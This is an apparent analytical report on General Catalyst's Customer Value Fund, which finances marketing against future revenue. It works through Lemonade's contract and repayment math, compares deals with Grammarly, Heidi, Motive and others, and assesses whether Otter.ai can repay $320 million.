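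Lemonade's 20% share of the income comes to $2.6 million over the first three years, which more than covers the $2 million it put in. From year four it keeps nearly all the income. If the income kept falling by 15% a year indefinitely, the cohort would bring in $33 million in all, or about $3.30 for every dollar of advertising. That is close to Lemonade's own 2023 estimate that it got back more than $3.

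If customers instead leave quickly and the cohort's income halves every year, the fund collects $4 million, then $2 million, then $1 million, and so on. The payments never exceed $8 million in total, so the fund never earns its 16%. From the fourth year on, the payments don't cover the 16% that builds up on the unpaid balance.

A short formula gives the point at which a cohort can repay in full. Let A be the advance, R the cohort's income in the first year, s the fund's share of that income, i the capped return and ρ (the Greek letter rho) the yearly dollar retention, which is assumed to stay constant. The fund receives sR after one year, sRρ after two, sRρ² after three, and so on. To an investor who wants a return of i, a dollar that arrives in a year is worth 1/(1+i) dollars today, and a dollar that arrives in two years is worth 1/(1+i)². Adding up all the payments at today's value gives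 sR/(1+i−ρ). The fund can earn its full return only if this is at least as much as it advanced:

sR / (1 + i − ρ) ≥ A

In the example, $4 million divided by (1.16 − ρ) must be at least $8 million, so retention must be at least 66%. At exactly 66%, the fund would approach its 16% without ever reaching it. With i set to zero, the formula gives 50%, the retention at which the fund only gets its money back.

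| Yearly dollar retention | Fund collects in all | Fund's yearly return | Debt cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $10.6 million | 16% | In year four |
| 70% | $11.1 million | 16% | After five years |
| 60% | $10.0 million | 10% | Never |
| 50% | $8.0 million | 0% | Never |
| 40% | $6.7 million | Loss | Never |

Lemonade pays more at 70% retention than at 85%, because its cap is a yearly rate, not the fixed sum General Catalyst described in its 2023 essay.

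Lemonade's dollar retention was 85% in June 2026 and 84% a year earlier, well above the 66% in the example. But those figures include price increases, extra policies and long-standing customers, who usually leave more slowly than new ones. The gap is probably large enough to allow for these effects. Even if a cohort kept only 70% of its income after the first year and 85% a year from then on, Lemonade would clear the debt in year four.

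The fund's return also depends on the advertising bringing in enough customers. At 85% retention, the fund earns its full return as long as the cohort's first-year income is at least $3.1 million, which is 38% less than in the example.

The $5 million is a reasonable guess. In the year to June 2026, annual premiums on Lemonade's current policies rose from $1,083 million to $1,434 million. With 85% retention, existing customers accounted for about $921 million of that, and new customers for about $513 million. Lemonade probably spent $200 million to $240 million on advertising that year. Each $10 million of advertising therefore won customers paying $21 million to $26 million a year in premiums, and 20% of that is $4 million to $5 million.

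### What Lemonade owes if a cohort disappoints

Lemonade has described its obligation in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In its quarterly report, it wrote that it will repay part of each advance, including the 16% return, "based upon an agreed schedule". That sounds like an ordinary loan with fixed payments. But in 2023, Lemonade wrote that if a cohort's payments stop, the investors alone bear the loss and have "no recourse" to other cohorts or to the company.

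The contract's wording supports the 2023 account. In the repayment clause that Law Insider reproduces, the company promises to pay investors their share of one cohort's income until they have received the agreed maximum from that cohort. If customers leave, there is less income to share, and the clause sets no date by which the company must make up the difference. The "agreed schedule" is therefore probably the timetable and percentages for the monthly payments.

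If every customer in the cohort whose income halves cancelled after the second year, the fund would have collected $6 million of its $8 million. On this reading, it couldn't recover the other $2 million from the customers who joined a month later.

Lemonade refers to "borrowings", "interest" and repayment even though it apparently owes the money only if its customers pay. Liang's remark about paying General Catalyst back would therefore be consistent with a similar contract.

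The investors have several protections against a bad cohort. The company must give General Catalyst continuous access to its internal data on customers and premiums, and must avoid anything likely to reduce the investors' share. The contract also includes "cohort threshold tests", which compare a cohort's monthly income with what the company spent to acquire its customers. In the example above, $5 million a year is about $417,000 a month, or 4.2% of the $10 million spent. The tests also cover customers from the 12 months before the contract began, so the investors could spot a problem before the first cohort they financed had much history.

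Failing a test most likely lets the investors reduce or stop their advances for later months. If so, Lemonade doesn't have to repay the advance for a failed cohort from its other revenue, but it could lose the funding for its next campaign.

The fund also doesn't share losses from claims, because it receives a fixed percentage of premiums however much Lemonade pays out. The California wildfires of January 2025 cost Lemonade $19.6 million after reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Premiums from the affected customers would still have counted in full toward the fund's share. Under a similar contract, Otter would bear the whole increase if transcription became more expensive to provide.

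### How the money appears in Lemonade's accounts

Lemonade records the advances as debt. On 30 June 2026 it reported $206.4 million in outstanding borrowings from General Catalyst, up from $158.1 million six months earlier. This is consistent with the claim that the investors bear the losses. American accounting rules generally treat money received in exchange for future revenue as debt if the investor's return is capped or if the company still has to do most of the work of earning that revenue, and both conditions apply to Lemonade.

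In the first half of 2026, Lemonade spent $118.7 million on advertising, of which General Catalyst advanced $89.9 million, or 76%. Over the same six months, Lemonade repaid $41.6 million of earlier advances and paid $12.5 million in interest, so it received $35.8 million more than it paid back. This can continue only while its advertising budget keeps growing, because with a steady budget its payments on old cohorts would in time exceed the new advances.

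The payments also give a rough idea of whether the cohorts are doing well. Lemonade paid the fund $54.1 million in half a year, an annual rate of 59% of the average balance. In the worked example, it pays 50% of the opening balance in the first year and 64% in the second. The real cohorts seem to be repaying at about the pace of a healthy one, although the total could include some bad months.

Interest expense for the half-year was $13.2 million, equal to 11% of the advertising budget. Lemonade counts it under general and administrative expense instead of sales and marketing, so a customer acquisition cost calculated from the marketing figures alone will be too low.

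Lemonade's preferred measure of profit, adjusted EBITDA, excludes the interest as well. The company still expects this measure to turn positive for the first time in the fourth quarter of 2026, as Cueto (2026) reported in *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money*. In the first half of the year, the adjusted loss was $35.8 million and the net loss was $79.2 million. Share-based pay accounts for most of the gap, but a company that finances its marketing this way will always look better on a measure that excludes the financing cost.

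Lemonade pays 16% even though it had almost $1.1 billion in cash and investments in June 2026, earning less than 4% a year. Its insurance subsidiaries held $810.5 million of that, and regulators restrict how much they can pay to the parent company. Only about $250 million was outside the subsidiaries, and most of that would be gone if Lemonade had paid for all its advertising itself.

### What the growth since 2023 shows

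Lemonade has grown much faster since the agreement began. In 2023 it planned for premium growth of 11% to 12%. By the third quarter of 2026 premiums were growing by 34% and had reached $1.55 billion a year, according to Cueto. In the year to June 2026, the number of customers rose 23% to 3.3 million and the average customer's premium rose 8%.

Lemonade's revenue rose from $429.8 million in 2023 to $737.9 million in 2025, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K*. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 75% higher than a year earlier, but this overstates the company's growth because Lemonade had begun to keep more of its premiums. It passed 27% of them to reinsurers in that half-year, down from 55% a year before. Excluding that change, growth was about 31%.

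The General Catalyst money probably helped, but Lemonade's growth would have sped up somewhat without it. In 2023 the company was holding back growth because capital had become expensive and state regulators had not yet approved all the price increases it needed to keep up with inflation. When it announced the financing, Lemonade said it would keep growth slow for the rest of the year while the new prices took effect. The approvals and the money arrived at about the same time, so the growth figures don't show how much each contributed.

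The growth also doesn't show that the new customers are profitable. Lemonade lost $202.2 million in 2024 and $165.5 million in 2025. *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the third-quarter loss rose to $43.7 million in 2026, from $37.5 million a year earlier. These losses aren't strong evidence against the financing either, because Lemonade records the full cost of advertising at once, so fast growth makes the current year look worse.

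For Lemonade's owners, the better comparison is with selling shares. At the company's mid-June 2026 market value of about $4.4 billion, selling enough new shares to replace the $206.4 million would have given the buyers about 4.5% of the company. Leaving aside the protection against failed cohorts, borrowing at 16% is cheaper than selling shares only if the shares then rise by more than 16% a year. Lemonade's managers may well expect that, but such a return is hard to achieve, which explains why they would look for cheaper financing.

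### Hannover Re's cheaper money

In June 2026, Lemonade found another source of financing, the German reinsurer Hannover Re. From January 2027, Hannover Re will be the only company financing Lemonade's new advertising. General Catalyst will keep collecting from the customer cohorts it has already financed, so Lemonade will take several years to pay off that expensive debt.

The new agreement has the same basic design as the old one. According to Lemonade's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed two days after signing, Hannover Re will advance up to 80% of each month's spending and collect a set percentage of the premiums from the customers that spending brings in. Once Hannover Re has received its money back plus an agreed return, Lemonade keeps the rest.

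| | General Catalyst | Hannover Re |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending advanced | 50% to 80% | Up to 80%, and no more than $20 million a month |
| Total available | $200 million in new advances for 2026 | $150 million outstanding at any time in 2027, $250 million in 2028 |
| Yearly return | 16% | Three-year US Treasury rate plus 5.8% |
| Source of repayment | Premiums from the cohort | Premiums from the cohort |
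| Financial covenants | None mentioned | Yes |

The three-year Treasury rate, which the American government pays to borrow for three years, was probably about 3.8% in the first half of 2026. That estimate fits the government rates Lemonade used to value its employees' share awards, which were 3.7% for two years and 3.9% for about seven. Hannover Re's money would therefore cost about 9.6%. For the cohort in the worked example, Lemonade would finish paying in year three instead of year four and pay $9.4 million instead of $10.6 million. The lower rate would save about $13 million a year on a balance of $206.4 million. Hannover Re's money would cost as much as General Catalyst's only if the Treasury rate rose above 10%.

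In return, Lemonade accepted financial covenants, which are conditions that often require a company to hold a minimum amount of cash or capital. The agreement also allows for cancellation and for an end to Hannover Re's commitment to provide more money. General Catalyst's contract has covenants too, but Lemonade calls them "standard customary" and said in 2023 that none were restrictive.

The difference would matter most in a bad year. If a series of wildfires used up much of Lemonade's capital, its customers might still pay their premiums on time. The cohorts would pass General Catalyst's threshold tests, but Lemonade could break a covenant with Hannover Re and lose its marketing money just when other lenders were also becoming cautious.

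The covenants are probably only part of the reason for the lower price. Hannover Re already reinsures Lemonade's policies, so it knows the customers and their claims well. It can also study three years of cohorts that General Catalyst financed when Lemonade was smaller and growing slowly. Otter has no obvious equivalent to Hannover Re, but if its new customers pay reliably for a few years, it too may find someone willing to charge less.

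Hannover Re's limits could constrain Lemonade before the covenants do. Lemonade spent almost $20 million a month on advertising in the first half of 2026, and 80% of that is about $16 million. If spending grows another 35%, as it did over the previous year, 80% of it will exceed the $20 million monthly maximum. Even at the 2026 pace, the balance would approach the $150 million limit by the end of 2027 if customers pay as they do in the worked example. Lemonade would have to fund any spending beyond those limits itself, because the agreement makes Hannover Re its only source of this kind of financing.

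## Grammarly, Heidi and other companies that took similar money

Grammarly, which sells subscriptions to software that corrects spelling and grammar and rewrites sentences, resembles Otter more than Lemonade does. About 40 million people were using it every day when the company took $1 billion from the Customer Value Fund in May 2025. General Catalyst received no shares. It gets a percentage of the revenue the money helps bring in, up to a cap, according to DealStreetAsia's *Grammarly bags $1b from General Catalyst to build AI productivity platform*, a republished Reuters report. The percentage and the cap are not public. WSGR, the law firm that advised Grammarly, calls the contract a "Customer Investment Agreement" rather than a loan or equity.

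Grammarly was profitable and had more than $700 million in yearly revenue, so it could have paid for a lot of marketing itself. But its new chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, wanted to turn a single writing tool into a set of AI products for office work. He told Reuters that the company needed to "bet big in our product development and in M&A". If the fund pays for marketing, Grammarly can spend its own money on developing products and buying other companies. Otter probably plans to free up money for product development in the same way.

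A bank would probably not have lent Grammarly as much. Cummings put the usual limit on bank loans at 20% to 33% of recurring revenue, which would be at most about $230 million for Grammarly.

Singhvi told Reuters that Grammarly's marketing worked like a machine, with a steady return on the money put in. But Sacra estimates that the number of daily users had grown by only about 7% a year since 2021, and that cheaper subscriptions made up a growing share of the consumer business. These trends would disappoint someone who had bought shares in 2021, but they matter less to the fund, which needs customers to behave as they did before.

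### The $13 billion valuation

Investors valued Grammarly at $13 billion in 2021, when interest rates were close to zero and software companies were expensive. That is more than 18 times its 2025 revenue. An anonymous investor said the company's value had since fallen sharply, according to Outlook Business' *Grammarly Secures $1 Billion in Non-Dilutive Capital from General Catalyst*.

To sell shares, Grammarly would have had to agree on a new price. Selling $1 billion of new shares would have given the buyers about 7% of the company at its 2021 valuation of $13 billion, or 17% at a hypothetical $5 billion. At the lower price, employees would also have learned that their stock options might be worthless. Sacra writes that the financing preserved the 2021 valuation, but it only postponed the question of what Grammarly was worth.

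Otter also last sold shares in 2021, so it may have liked the idea of not having to set a new share price. But it was tiny then and is probably worth more now.

General Catalyst has also owned shares in Grammarly since 2017, and they should rise in value if the marketing works. Innolope's *Superhuman Platform Inc. raised $1.0B*, a summary of a securities filing, lists General Catalyst's chief executive, Taneja, as a director. The Customer Value Fund has different investors from General Catalyst's venture funds, which could create a conflict. Cheap marketing money for Grammarly would help the venture investors at the expense of the Customer Value Fund's, though there is no sign that this happened. General Catalyst isn't known to own any of Otter, so it has no apparent reason of this kind to offer Otter generous terms.

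### What Grammarly has done since

Grammarly started buying companies almost at once. On 1 July 2025 it announced that it would acquire Superhuman, which makes an email program, for an undisclosed price (SiliconANGLE, *Grammarly acquires email client developer Superhuman*, 2025). Investors had valued Superhuman at $825 million in 2021 (Asplund, *Why Grammarly bought Superhuman*, 2025). Grammarly later renamed the whole company Superhuman and kept "Grammarly" for the writing assistant.

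Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, agreed in June 2026 to buy GPTZero, whose software detects text written by AI, according to Dina's *Superhuman buys GPTZero* (2026). It also bought Fathom, according to *Superhuman acquiert Fathom pour intégrer la transcription, les résumés et l'intelligence conversationnelle*, a report on a French technology site. Fathom makes an AI notetaker, so the Customer Value Fund is now financing two direct competitors, Otter and Superhuman. In December, Superhuman bought Hoop, which builds to-do lists automatically, according to AlleyWatch's *Superhuman Acquires Hoop, the AI Task Manager Built by Trello’s Early Executives* (2026).

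The effect on revenue is much less clear. Asplund estimated that Grammarly's annual recurring revenue rose from $650 million at the end of 2024 to $700 million in May 2025, before the money could have had any effect. *Superhuman Expands Its Go AI Assistant Across the Whole Suite* (Faisal, November 2026) reported that Grammarly had more than $700 million in revenue and about 40 million daily users, citing the chief executive for the revenue figure. Both numbers were the same 18 months earlier.

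The figures may be old. Executives often repeat a round number long after the company has passed it, and this one seems to cover only the writing assistant. But if revenue had jumped to $1 billion, the company would probably have said so.

The fund could be doing well even if Grammarly's revenue was flat. Suppose subscribers pay Grammarly $700 million a year, and it loses a quarter of that each year to cancellations. It then has to win new customers worth $175 million a year to stay the same size. If the contract counts all new customers, as the fund's contracts seem to, the fund takes its share of that $175 million and can earn its full return without Grammarly growing. Until Grammarly had paid the fund in full for those customers, it would have less cash left over than its revenue suggests.

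The same could happen at Otter, where marketing that mainly replaced lost subscribers would satisfy the fund but miss Liang's target for enterprise revenue.

### Heidi: an AI notetaker for doctors

Heidi's product is the closest to Otter's. The Melbourne company makes software that listens to medical appointments and writes the doctor's notes. On 22 September 2026 it announced $340 million in financing, of which $240 million came from the Customer Value Fund. The other $100 million came from investors who bought shares at a valuation of $900 million, almost double the $465 million valuation in October 2025.

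Heidi will use the fund's money mainly to support sales to hospitals and other large customers, according to *Heidi Secures $340M to Transition from Clinical Documentation to Supervised Agentic Execution* (Pennic, 2026). The money from shares can then go to research, clinical safety and applications to regulators. General Catalyst recommended almost exactly this division in its 2023 essay. If Heidi had raised all $340 million by selling shares at the same price, the new investors would have received about 30% of the company instead of 11%. Otter sold no shares alongside its financing, so it has to pay for its riskier projects out of its own revenue.

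The two companies also win customers in similar ways. According to Sacra, Heidi gives away unlimited transcription and standard notes, then sells subscriptions to individual clinicians and contracts to organisations. The venture firm Blackbird writes that many large accounts began with groups of doctors already using the software, though it has owned part of Heidi since 2021 and has an interest in saying so. Heidi's large contracts include one covering every emergency department in New Zealand, and it is the only supplier to NHS England Midlands, part of England's public health service.

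So free users can lead to large contracts, which is what Otter is counting on. But doctors are easier to convert than office workers because they have to write notes after every appointment, whereas most people can leave a meeting without writing anything down.

Nearly all of Heidi's revenue is new, so it is hard to judge how steady it is. Annual recurring revenue grew from $1 million to $50 million in the two years to April 2026. If it grew at a constant rate, it was about $7 million in April 2025, and roughly 86% of the April 2026 revenue was less than a year old. Some of that presumably came from existing customers who bought more, but the fund can't have seen many customers reach their second renewal, and it may need three years of payments to earn its return.

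Heidi's usage figures show slower growth than its revenue does. The company said its software had supported more than 175 million patient visits, up from 73 million the previous October, but that is a cumulative total, which can only rise. Weekly visits rose 40%, from about 2 million to 2.8 million.

Heidi also employs close to 600 people. On April's revenue, that is about $83,000 per employee, so the company is very likely still losing money and would have struggled to pay for a big sales campaign itself.

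Dina, citing Bloomberg, called the financing "debt-like" and reported that General Catalyst holds neither shares nor warrants in Heidi. The fund takes a capped share of the revenue from the marketing it pays for, "on top of getting its money back". The same payments probably cover both the $240 million advance and General Catalyst's return, as they do at Lemonade, but the wording could also mean that Heidi must repay the advance whatever happens and then share revenue.

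### Motive: $1.3 billion instead of a stock market listing

Motive, which makes fleet management software, has the best published evidence among these companies that its customers stay. When it announced its $1.3 billion from the Customer Value Fund, it reported dollar retention of more than 120% among customers that pay over $100,000 a year (Motive, 2026).

Retention that high would make the fund's money very safe. In the formula from Lemonade's contract, the unpaid balance grows by 16% a year. If a cohort's payments grow by 20% a year, they eventually pay off the balance, however small they start. No cohort's payments grow that fast forever, but the fund only needs the growth to last a few years.

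The figure covers only Motive's largest customers. Motive gave no retention figure for the rest of its nearly 100,000 customers, many of which are small businesses. Recurring revenue from large customers grew by nearly 60% in a year while total recurring revenue grew by 30%, so revenue from smaller customers must have grown much more slowly. Otter hopes for the same pattern but has published no retention figure for either organisations or individuals.

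Motive had planned an initial public offering on the New York Stock Exchange and filed a registration statement in December 2025. It agreed to the financing nine months later, so the filing can't contain the terms, and Motive gave neither the terms nor a valuation when it announced the deal. If it had gone public with the contract in place, it would probably have had to publish at least part of the contract, as Lemonade did. Motive withdrew the filing, so it has no such obligation.

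Motive's chief executive, Shoaib Makani, told the trade publication FreightWaves that "we can continue to operate privately, but with the resources to invest aggressively", as The Next Web reported. Motive presumably also wanted to avoid dilution. Its last valuation on record is $2.85 billion, from Cooley's *Motive Raises $150 Million in Series F Funding* (2022). At that price, selling $1.3 billion of new shares would have given the buyers 31% of the company. Motive has grown since then, and at ten times its recurring revenue (an invented multiple) it would be worth $6 billion. The same sale would still have given the buyers about 18%.

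A stock market listing would have let Motive's employees and early investors sell their shares. The fund's money doesn't do that, at least if it goes to sales and marketing, so they have to wait. Otter's shareholders could have to wait too, because a company with $320 million for marketing has less need to go public soon.

### Musely, Function Health and Mirage

Musely sells prescription skin and hormone treatments. Patients consult a doctor through its website, and its own pharmacies prepare and ship the medicine. In May 2026 Musely took more than $360 million from the fund, nine times the roughly $40 million it had previously raised from investors.

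Musely has had positive cash flow since it moved into prescription skincare in 2019, according to Tech Observer. Its revenue has grown by an average of 50% a year. But its cash limits how much it can advertise, and its founder, Jack Jia, has said that winning customers is very expensive for companies that sell directly to consumers.

Musely has served 1.2 million patients. If it spent the whole $360 million on attracting another 1.2 million, it could spend $300 on each. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how long patients keep renewing their prescriptions, which Musely has not disclosed. Some presumably stop when their skin improves, a problem Grammarly and Otter don't have.

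According to BeautyMatter's *Musely Secures $360 Million from General Catalyst* (2026), the fund's terms were better than those of an ordinary bank loan and much less costly than selling shares. The comparison with a loan is surprising if Musely pays anything like Lemonade's 16%, because a company with years of positive cash flow could normally borrow from a bank for less. "Better" may refer to the lack of fixed payments, or to the amount, since few banks would lend such a company $360 million. Musely may also have negotiated a lower rate than Lemonade.

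Function Health, which sells blood tests and body scans directly to consumers, took $450 million in August 2026, eight months after raising $298 million by selling shares. *Beyond Annual Physicals* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the basic membership costs $365 a year and covers more than 160 measurements. Even if the tests cost nothing, repaying $450 million would take the fees from more than 1.2 million year-long memberships, and the laboratory work must use up a good part of each fee. Otter has an advantage here because software companies spend much less on serving each customer.

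Function's revenue is not public. Many people may decide after one set of normal results that they don't need to be tested again. The company has bought a supplement-tracking service and a network of people who draw blood at customers' homes. These purchases might give members more reasons to stay, or just add costs.

Mirage had the smallest deal, $75 million in March 2026. Its main product, Captions, is an app for making and editing videos with AI. Mirage says more than 20 million people have used it, including small businesses such as a New York dentist and a Lithuanian nutritionist. The company did not disclose its revenue or how many of those people pay. It plans to use the money largely to expand in Asia.

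Mirage's chief executive, Gaurav Misra, wanted a bigger marketing budget because he thinks a good product protects a company less than it used to. AI has made software faster to build, he said, so the advantage goes to whoever reaches customers most efficiently. He has a point, but the same trend makes the fund's advances riskier. If competitors can copy a video editor in a few months, customers can leave just as quickly, and the cohorts Mirage won in 2024 are a poor guide to those it will win in 2027. AI notetakers face the same risk.

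General Catalyst also owns shares in Mirage. As with Grammarly and Lemonade, it knew the company before the fund advanced any money.

### The deals compared

The table uses annual recurring revenue where the companies gave it and annual revenue for Grammarly. Several figures are minimums or months old, so the percentages are approximate.

| Company and date | From the fund | Yearly revenue | Shares sold in the same announcement | Disclosed terms | Financing as a share of revenue |
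|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammarly, May 2025 | $1 billion | Over $700 million | None | Capped percentage of revenue from the marketing | 143% |
| Mirage, March 2026 | $75 million | Not disclosed | None | None | Unknown |
| Musely, May 2026 | Over $360 million | Not disclosed | None | Fixed, capped percentage of revenue from the marketing | Unknown |
| Function Health, August 2026 | $450 million | Not disclosed | None | None | Unknown |
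| Motive, September 2026 | Over $1.3 billion | Over $600 million | None mentioned | None, apart from Singhvi's board seat | 217% |
| Heidi, September 2026 | $240 million | $50 million (April 2026) | $100 million | Capped share of revenue from the marketing, no warrants | 480% |
| Otter, October 2026 | $320 million | Over $100 million (2025) | None | Repayment with interest as the marketing brings in revenue | 320% |

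Otter took more for its size than any company in the table except Heidi. If each company drew its money evenly over four years, the yearly amount would equal 36% of annual revenue for Grammarly, 54% for Motive, 80% for Otter and 120% for Heidi. Lemonade's $200 million for 2026 was 27% of its 2025 revenue. Otter's real percentage is lower if it has grown since it announced $100 million in recurring revenue. At $150 million, it would be 53%, about the same as Motive's. Unlike Motive, though, Otter has not shown that its largest customers stay and spend more.

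Grammarly, Musely and Heidi all agreed to pay a capped share of the revenue from the marketing that the financing funded, so Otter's contract probably works that way too.

The six deals from 2026 add up to more than $2.7 billion. In 2024 the fund was advancing at least $100 million a month, and at that rate these deals alone would take more than two years to fund. The fund has surely grown since then, but the total still makes it more likely that the announced amounts, including Otter's, are limits on what companies can draw over several years.

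All these numbers come from companies that had just signed, or from their investors. The growth they reported came before the money arrived, so it helps explain why the fund chose them but not what its money achieved. Heidi, for instance, had reached $50 million in recurring revenue five months before it announced the financing.

The fund had financed nearly 50 companies by May 2025, according to DealStreetAsia, but Lemonade is the only one known to report regularly on what it has repaid. If a campaign failed, the fund would probably stop its advances and the company would cut its marketing, and neither would have much reason to announce it. A fair number of campaigns could therefore have failed without any announcement, even though a few companies have announced successes. CalPERS's returns suggest, however, that losses had not been severe by mid-2026.

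A second financing would be better evidence than a first, because by then both sides have seen how long the customers stay. Lemonade's financing, for example, has been extended twice. General Catalyst's decision on whether to give Otter more after the first $320 million will be more informative than its decision in October 2026.

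## Whether Otter can earn enough to repay the money

Otter passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in March 2025 and doesn't appear to have announced a higher figure since. That December, *Otter.ai Caps Transformational 2025 with $100M ARR Milestone* still gave the figure as "$100M+". Otter also reused Liang's March quotation about the milestone, changing "over 25 million Otter users" to "over 35 million" but keeping the same revenue figure.

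Otter's recurring revenue grew 56% in the year to March 2025, according to Sacra's *Pocket at $27M annualized revenue*. At that pace, it would have reached about $200 million by October 2026. Otter would probably have mentioned that when it announced the financing, so growth has most likely slowed. If revenue had grown 20% a year instead, it would be about $133 million.

Sacra's estimates are rough, however. Asplund estimated in *Otter at $100M ARR* that recurring revenue was $81 million at the end of 2024. With 56% growth over the year to March 2025, that would mean Otter added about $17 million in the last nine months of 2024 and then $19 million in the first three months of 2025. Either sales jumped early in 2025 or one of the estimates is inaccurate.

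Otter reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue with fewer than 200 employees. It had raised at most about $73 million in its history and apparently sold no shares after 2021, so it can't have been losing much money. That is reassuring in a borrower, but a company that roughly breaks even has little profit with which to repay $320 million, so most of the money will have to come from new customers.

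### How many of the 40 million people use and pay for Otter

Otter's figures suggest that many of its 40 million users hardly use the product. In March 2025 Otter reported more than 25 million users and more than 1 billion meetings, or about 40 meetings per user since the company began. Someone with ten meetings a week would reach 40 in a month. Otter was still using the 1 billion figure in October 2026, so the total may now be much higher. But even 2 billion meetings would average only 50 for each of the 40 million users.

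Otter also reported more than 30 million action items in its April 2026 product announcement, *Otter.ai Evolves from AI Notetaker to Create $100B Enterprise Conversational Knowledge Engine*. That is less than one for each of the 35 million users it reported at the time. Some of Otter's tools for action items are fairly new, but the total is low for a company that wants to charge organisations for turning meetings into tasks.

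Asplund, who is outside the company, estimates that about 3% of users pay. Liang won't disclose the real share. If 3% of 25 million users pay, Otter would have 750,000 paying customers, who would each have paid an average of $133 a year, or $11 a month. That is between the prices of the Pro and Business plans, so the estimate is plausible.

It also gives a rough idea of how much organisations were paying. If every paying customer was on either the $100-a-year Pro plan or the $240-a-year Business plan, about 180,000 were on Business and brought in $43 million. Enterprise customers and the small teams that buy the Business plan would together have brought in roughly that amount at most, so enterprise revenue alone was probably well under $43 million in early 2025, although it may have grown a lot since.

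### How free users spread the product

Otter has mostly relied on its users' meetings for advertising. When one user brings Otter's notetaker to a call, everyone else can see it and may receive its notes afterwards. Some of them then connect their own calendars, and Otter joins their meetings too. Asplund estimates that each call exposes about 7.5 new people to Otter. If one in 100 of those people signed up (a hypothetical rate), Otter would gain a user about every 13 calls.

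Sacra estimates that this costs Otter only about $0.32 per new user, or $11 per paying customer if 3% pay. A Pro subscriber pays that much in less than two months. The salary Otter offered for one salesperson in April would be enough to acquire about 18,000 paying customers this way.

But Otter can't just use General Catalyst's money to acquire more users the way it has so far. At $0.32 each, $320 million would pay for a billion users, and the number of meetings limits how fast the product can spread through them. Otter therefore has to spend the new money on customers who cost more to reach.

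Otter may also be weakening this free advertising. Since October 2025 it has offered a desktop app that can record a meeting without adding a visible participant to the call. Users may find that less awkward, but other people on it are less likely to discover Otter.

### Turning scattered users into a company contract

Otter reports having users at 86% of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue), or about 430 companies, but it could be counting companies where only one employee uses it. UC Today's *The AI Colleague Who Never Forgets* (2025) noted that many office workers still use Otter on individual accounts.

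SaaStr's *From 0 to 1 Billion Meetings* describes how Otter turns such accounts into larger sales. Otter tracks usage within an organisation to find the departments that use the product most. Enthusiastic employees help win over their colleagues, and Otter shows the usage data to whoever can approve a contract. A salesperson who can tell a manager that 60 of her staff recorded meetings last month has a much easier start than one who makes a cold call.

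Sales departments are a natural place for Otter to look for revenue first. Sacra estimates that sales teams make up 31% of users across AI notetakers but bring in 68% of the revenue, nearly five times as much per user as everyone else. They pay higher prices, and Sacra found that more of them stay for at least a year.

The organisation's main reason to pay for accounts that its employees already have is control. An IT department may not know who is recording meetings or where the transcripts go. Under a company contract, it can manage the accounts centrally and decide how long to keep recordings. In July 2025 Otter announced that it complied with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical information, so it can now also sell to hospitals.

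The same concerns can also prevent the sale. A security team that learns employees have been recording meetings on personal accounts may ban Otter instead of buying it. And a company with 40 satisfied users may need only 40 licences.

Otter hired two executives to lead this work in 2026. Kenny Scannell became chief revenue officer by early April, in charge of sales, partnerships and post-sale customer support. He had run global sales at the software company Rocketlane and, before that, the webinar and events products at Zoom, according to *Otter.ai appoints Kenny Scannell as Chief Revenue Officer to accelerate global growth*. Alex Gay joined as head of marketing over the summer. At Superhuman, he had worked on the company's name change and its move beyond the Grammarly writing assistant. Otter wants to make a similar move beyond its notetaker.

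Both have relevant experience, but neither has had long to show results. Otter had planned to hire a head of sales as early as 2021, but its sales team was still small in October 2026, so the fund is relying mostly on a sales operation that Otter has yet to build.

Even modest success would matter to a company of Otter's size. If one in ten of the 430 companies signed a contract for $200,000 a year, the bottom of the range in Otter's July job advertisement, Otter would gain $8.6 million a year, or $86 million if all of them signed.

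### What repaying $320 million would take

The formula from Lemonade's contract gives the minimum that new customers must pay the fund in their first year for the fund to earn its full return. Neither company has disclosed Otter's rate, so the table uses Lemonade's 16% and a lower 10%. The table also treats the whole $320 million as if Otter had drawn it at once.

| Dollar retention each year | First-year payments to the fund at a 16% return | First-year payments at a 10% return |
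|---|---|---|
| 85% | $99 million | $80 million |
| 66% | $160 million | $141 million |
| 50% | $211 million | $192 million |

At 16% interest, the payments would equal almost all of Otter's $100 million in recurring revenue in the best case and more than twice that revenue in the worst. Retention affects the payments much more than the interest rate does. A fall in retention from 85% to 66% adds about $61 million to the first-year payments, while a rise in the interest rate from 10% to 16% adds only $19 million.

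These are also minimums. At these levels, the fund approaches its full return but never reaches it. To finish paying in four years at 16% interest and 85% retention, Otter would have to pay about $139 million in the first year.

The fund gets only part of what customers pay, so revenue has to be even higher. Sacra puts Otter's gross margin at 70% to 80%. If the margin is 75% and the fund takes 80% of the gross margin from new customers, it would get 60 cents of every dollar they pay. For the fund to collect $99 million, new customers would have to pay Otter $165 million in their first year, on top of what existing customers pay.

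Otter has no realistic chance of adding that much revenue in a year. It couldn't cover the payments from its existing business either, because $100 million of revenue at a 75% margin leaves $75 million, from which Otter also has to pay its engineers. General Catalyst can see this too, which is another reason to think Otter will draw the money over several years.

### If Otter draws the money in stages

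Suppose that Otter spends $100 million a year on sales and marketing for four years, and the fund advances $80 million of it each year. The fund earns 16%, and dollar retention is 85% for both new and existing customers. Existing customers were paying $100 million a year before the first advance. In millions of dollars, the least that Otter would need looks like this:

| Year | Revenue from new customers | Total revenue | Payments to the fund | Left for everything else |
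|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 126 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 76 | 149 | 46 | 46 |
| 3 | 106 | 168 | 64 | 42 |
| 4 | 132 | 184 | 79 | 39 |

The last column is what remains after the cost of serving customers, the payments to the fund, and Otter's one-fifth share of the marketing budget.

Drawing the money in stages makes repayment look much more achievable. Total revenue must grow about 16% a year on average, and Otter was growing more than three times as fast in early 2025. The first year is harder because revenue must rise by 26%. But if Business and Enterprise customers together were paying about $43 million, doubling that would cover the $41 million of new revenue needed that year.

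The last column shows that Otter has less money for engineers, offices and everything else in year four than in year one, even though its revenue is 84% higher than at the start. Most of the benefit of the marketing has gone to the fund. Otter's shareholders therefore need it to do considerably better than the fund's minimum.

If each $100 million of marketing brought in $60 million in new yearly revenue instead of $41 million, Otter would have about $53 million left in year four. It would also finish repaying the first $80 million advance that year, having paid about $110 million in total, and would then keep all the revenue from the customers gained with that advance.

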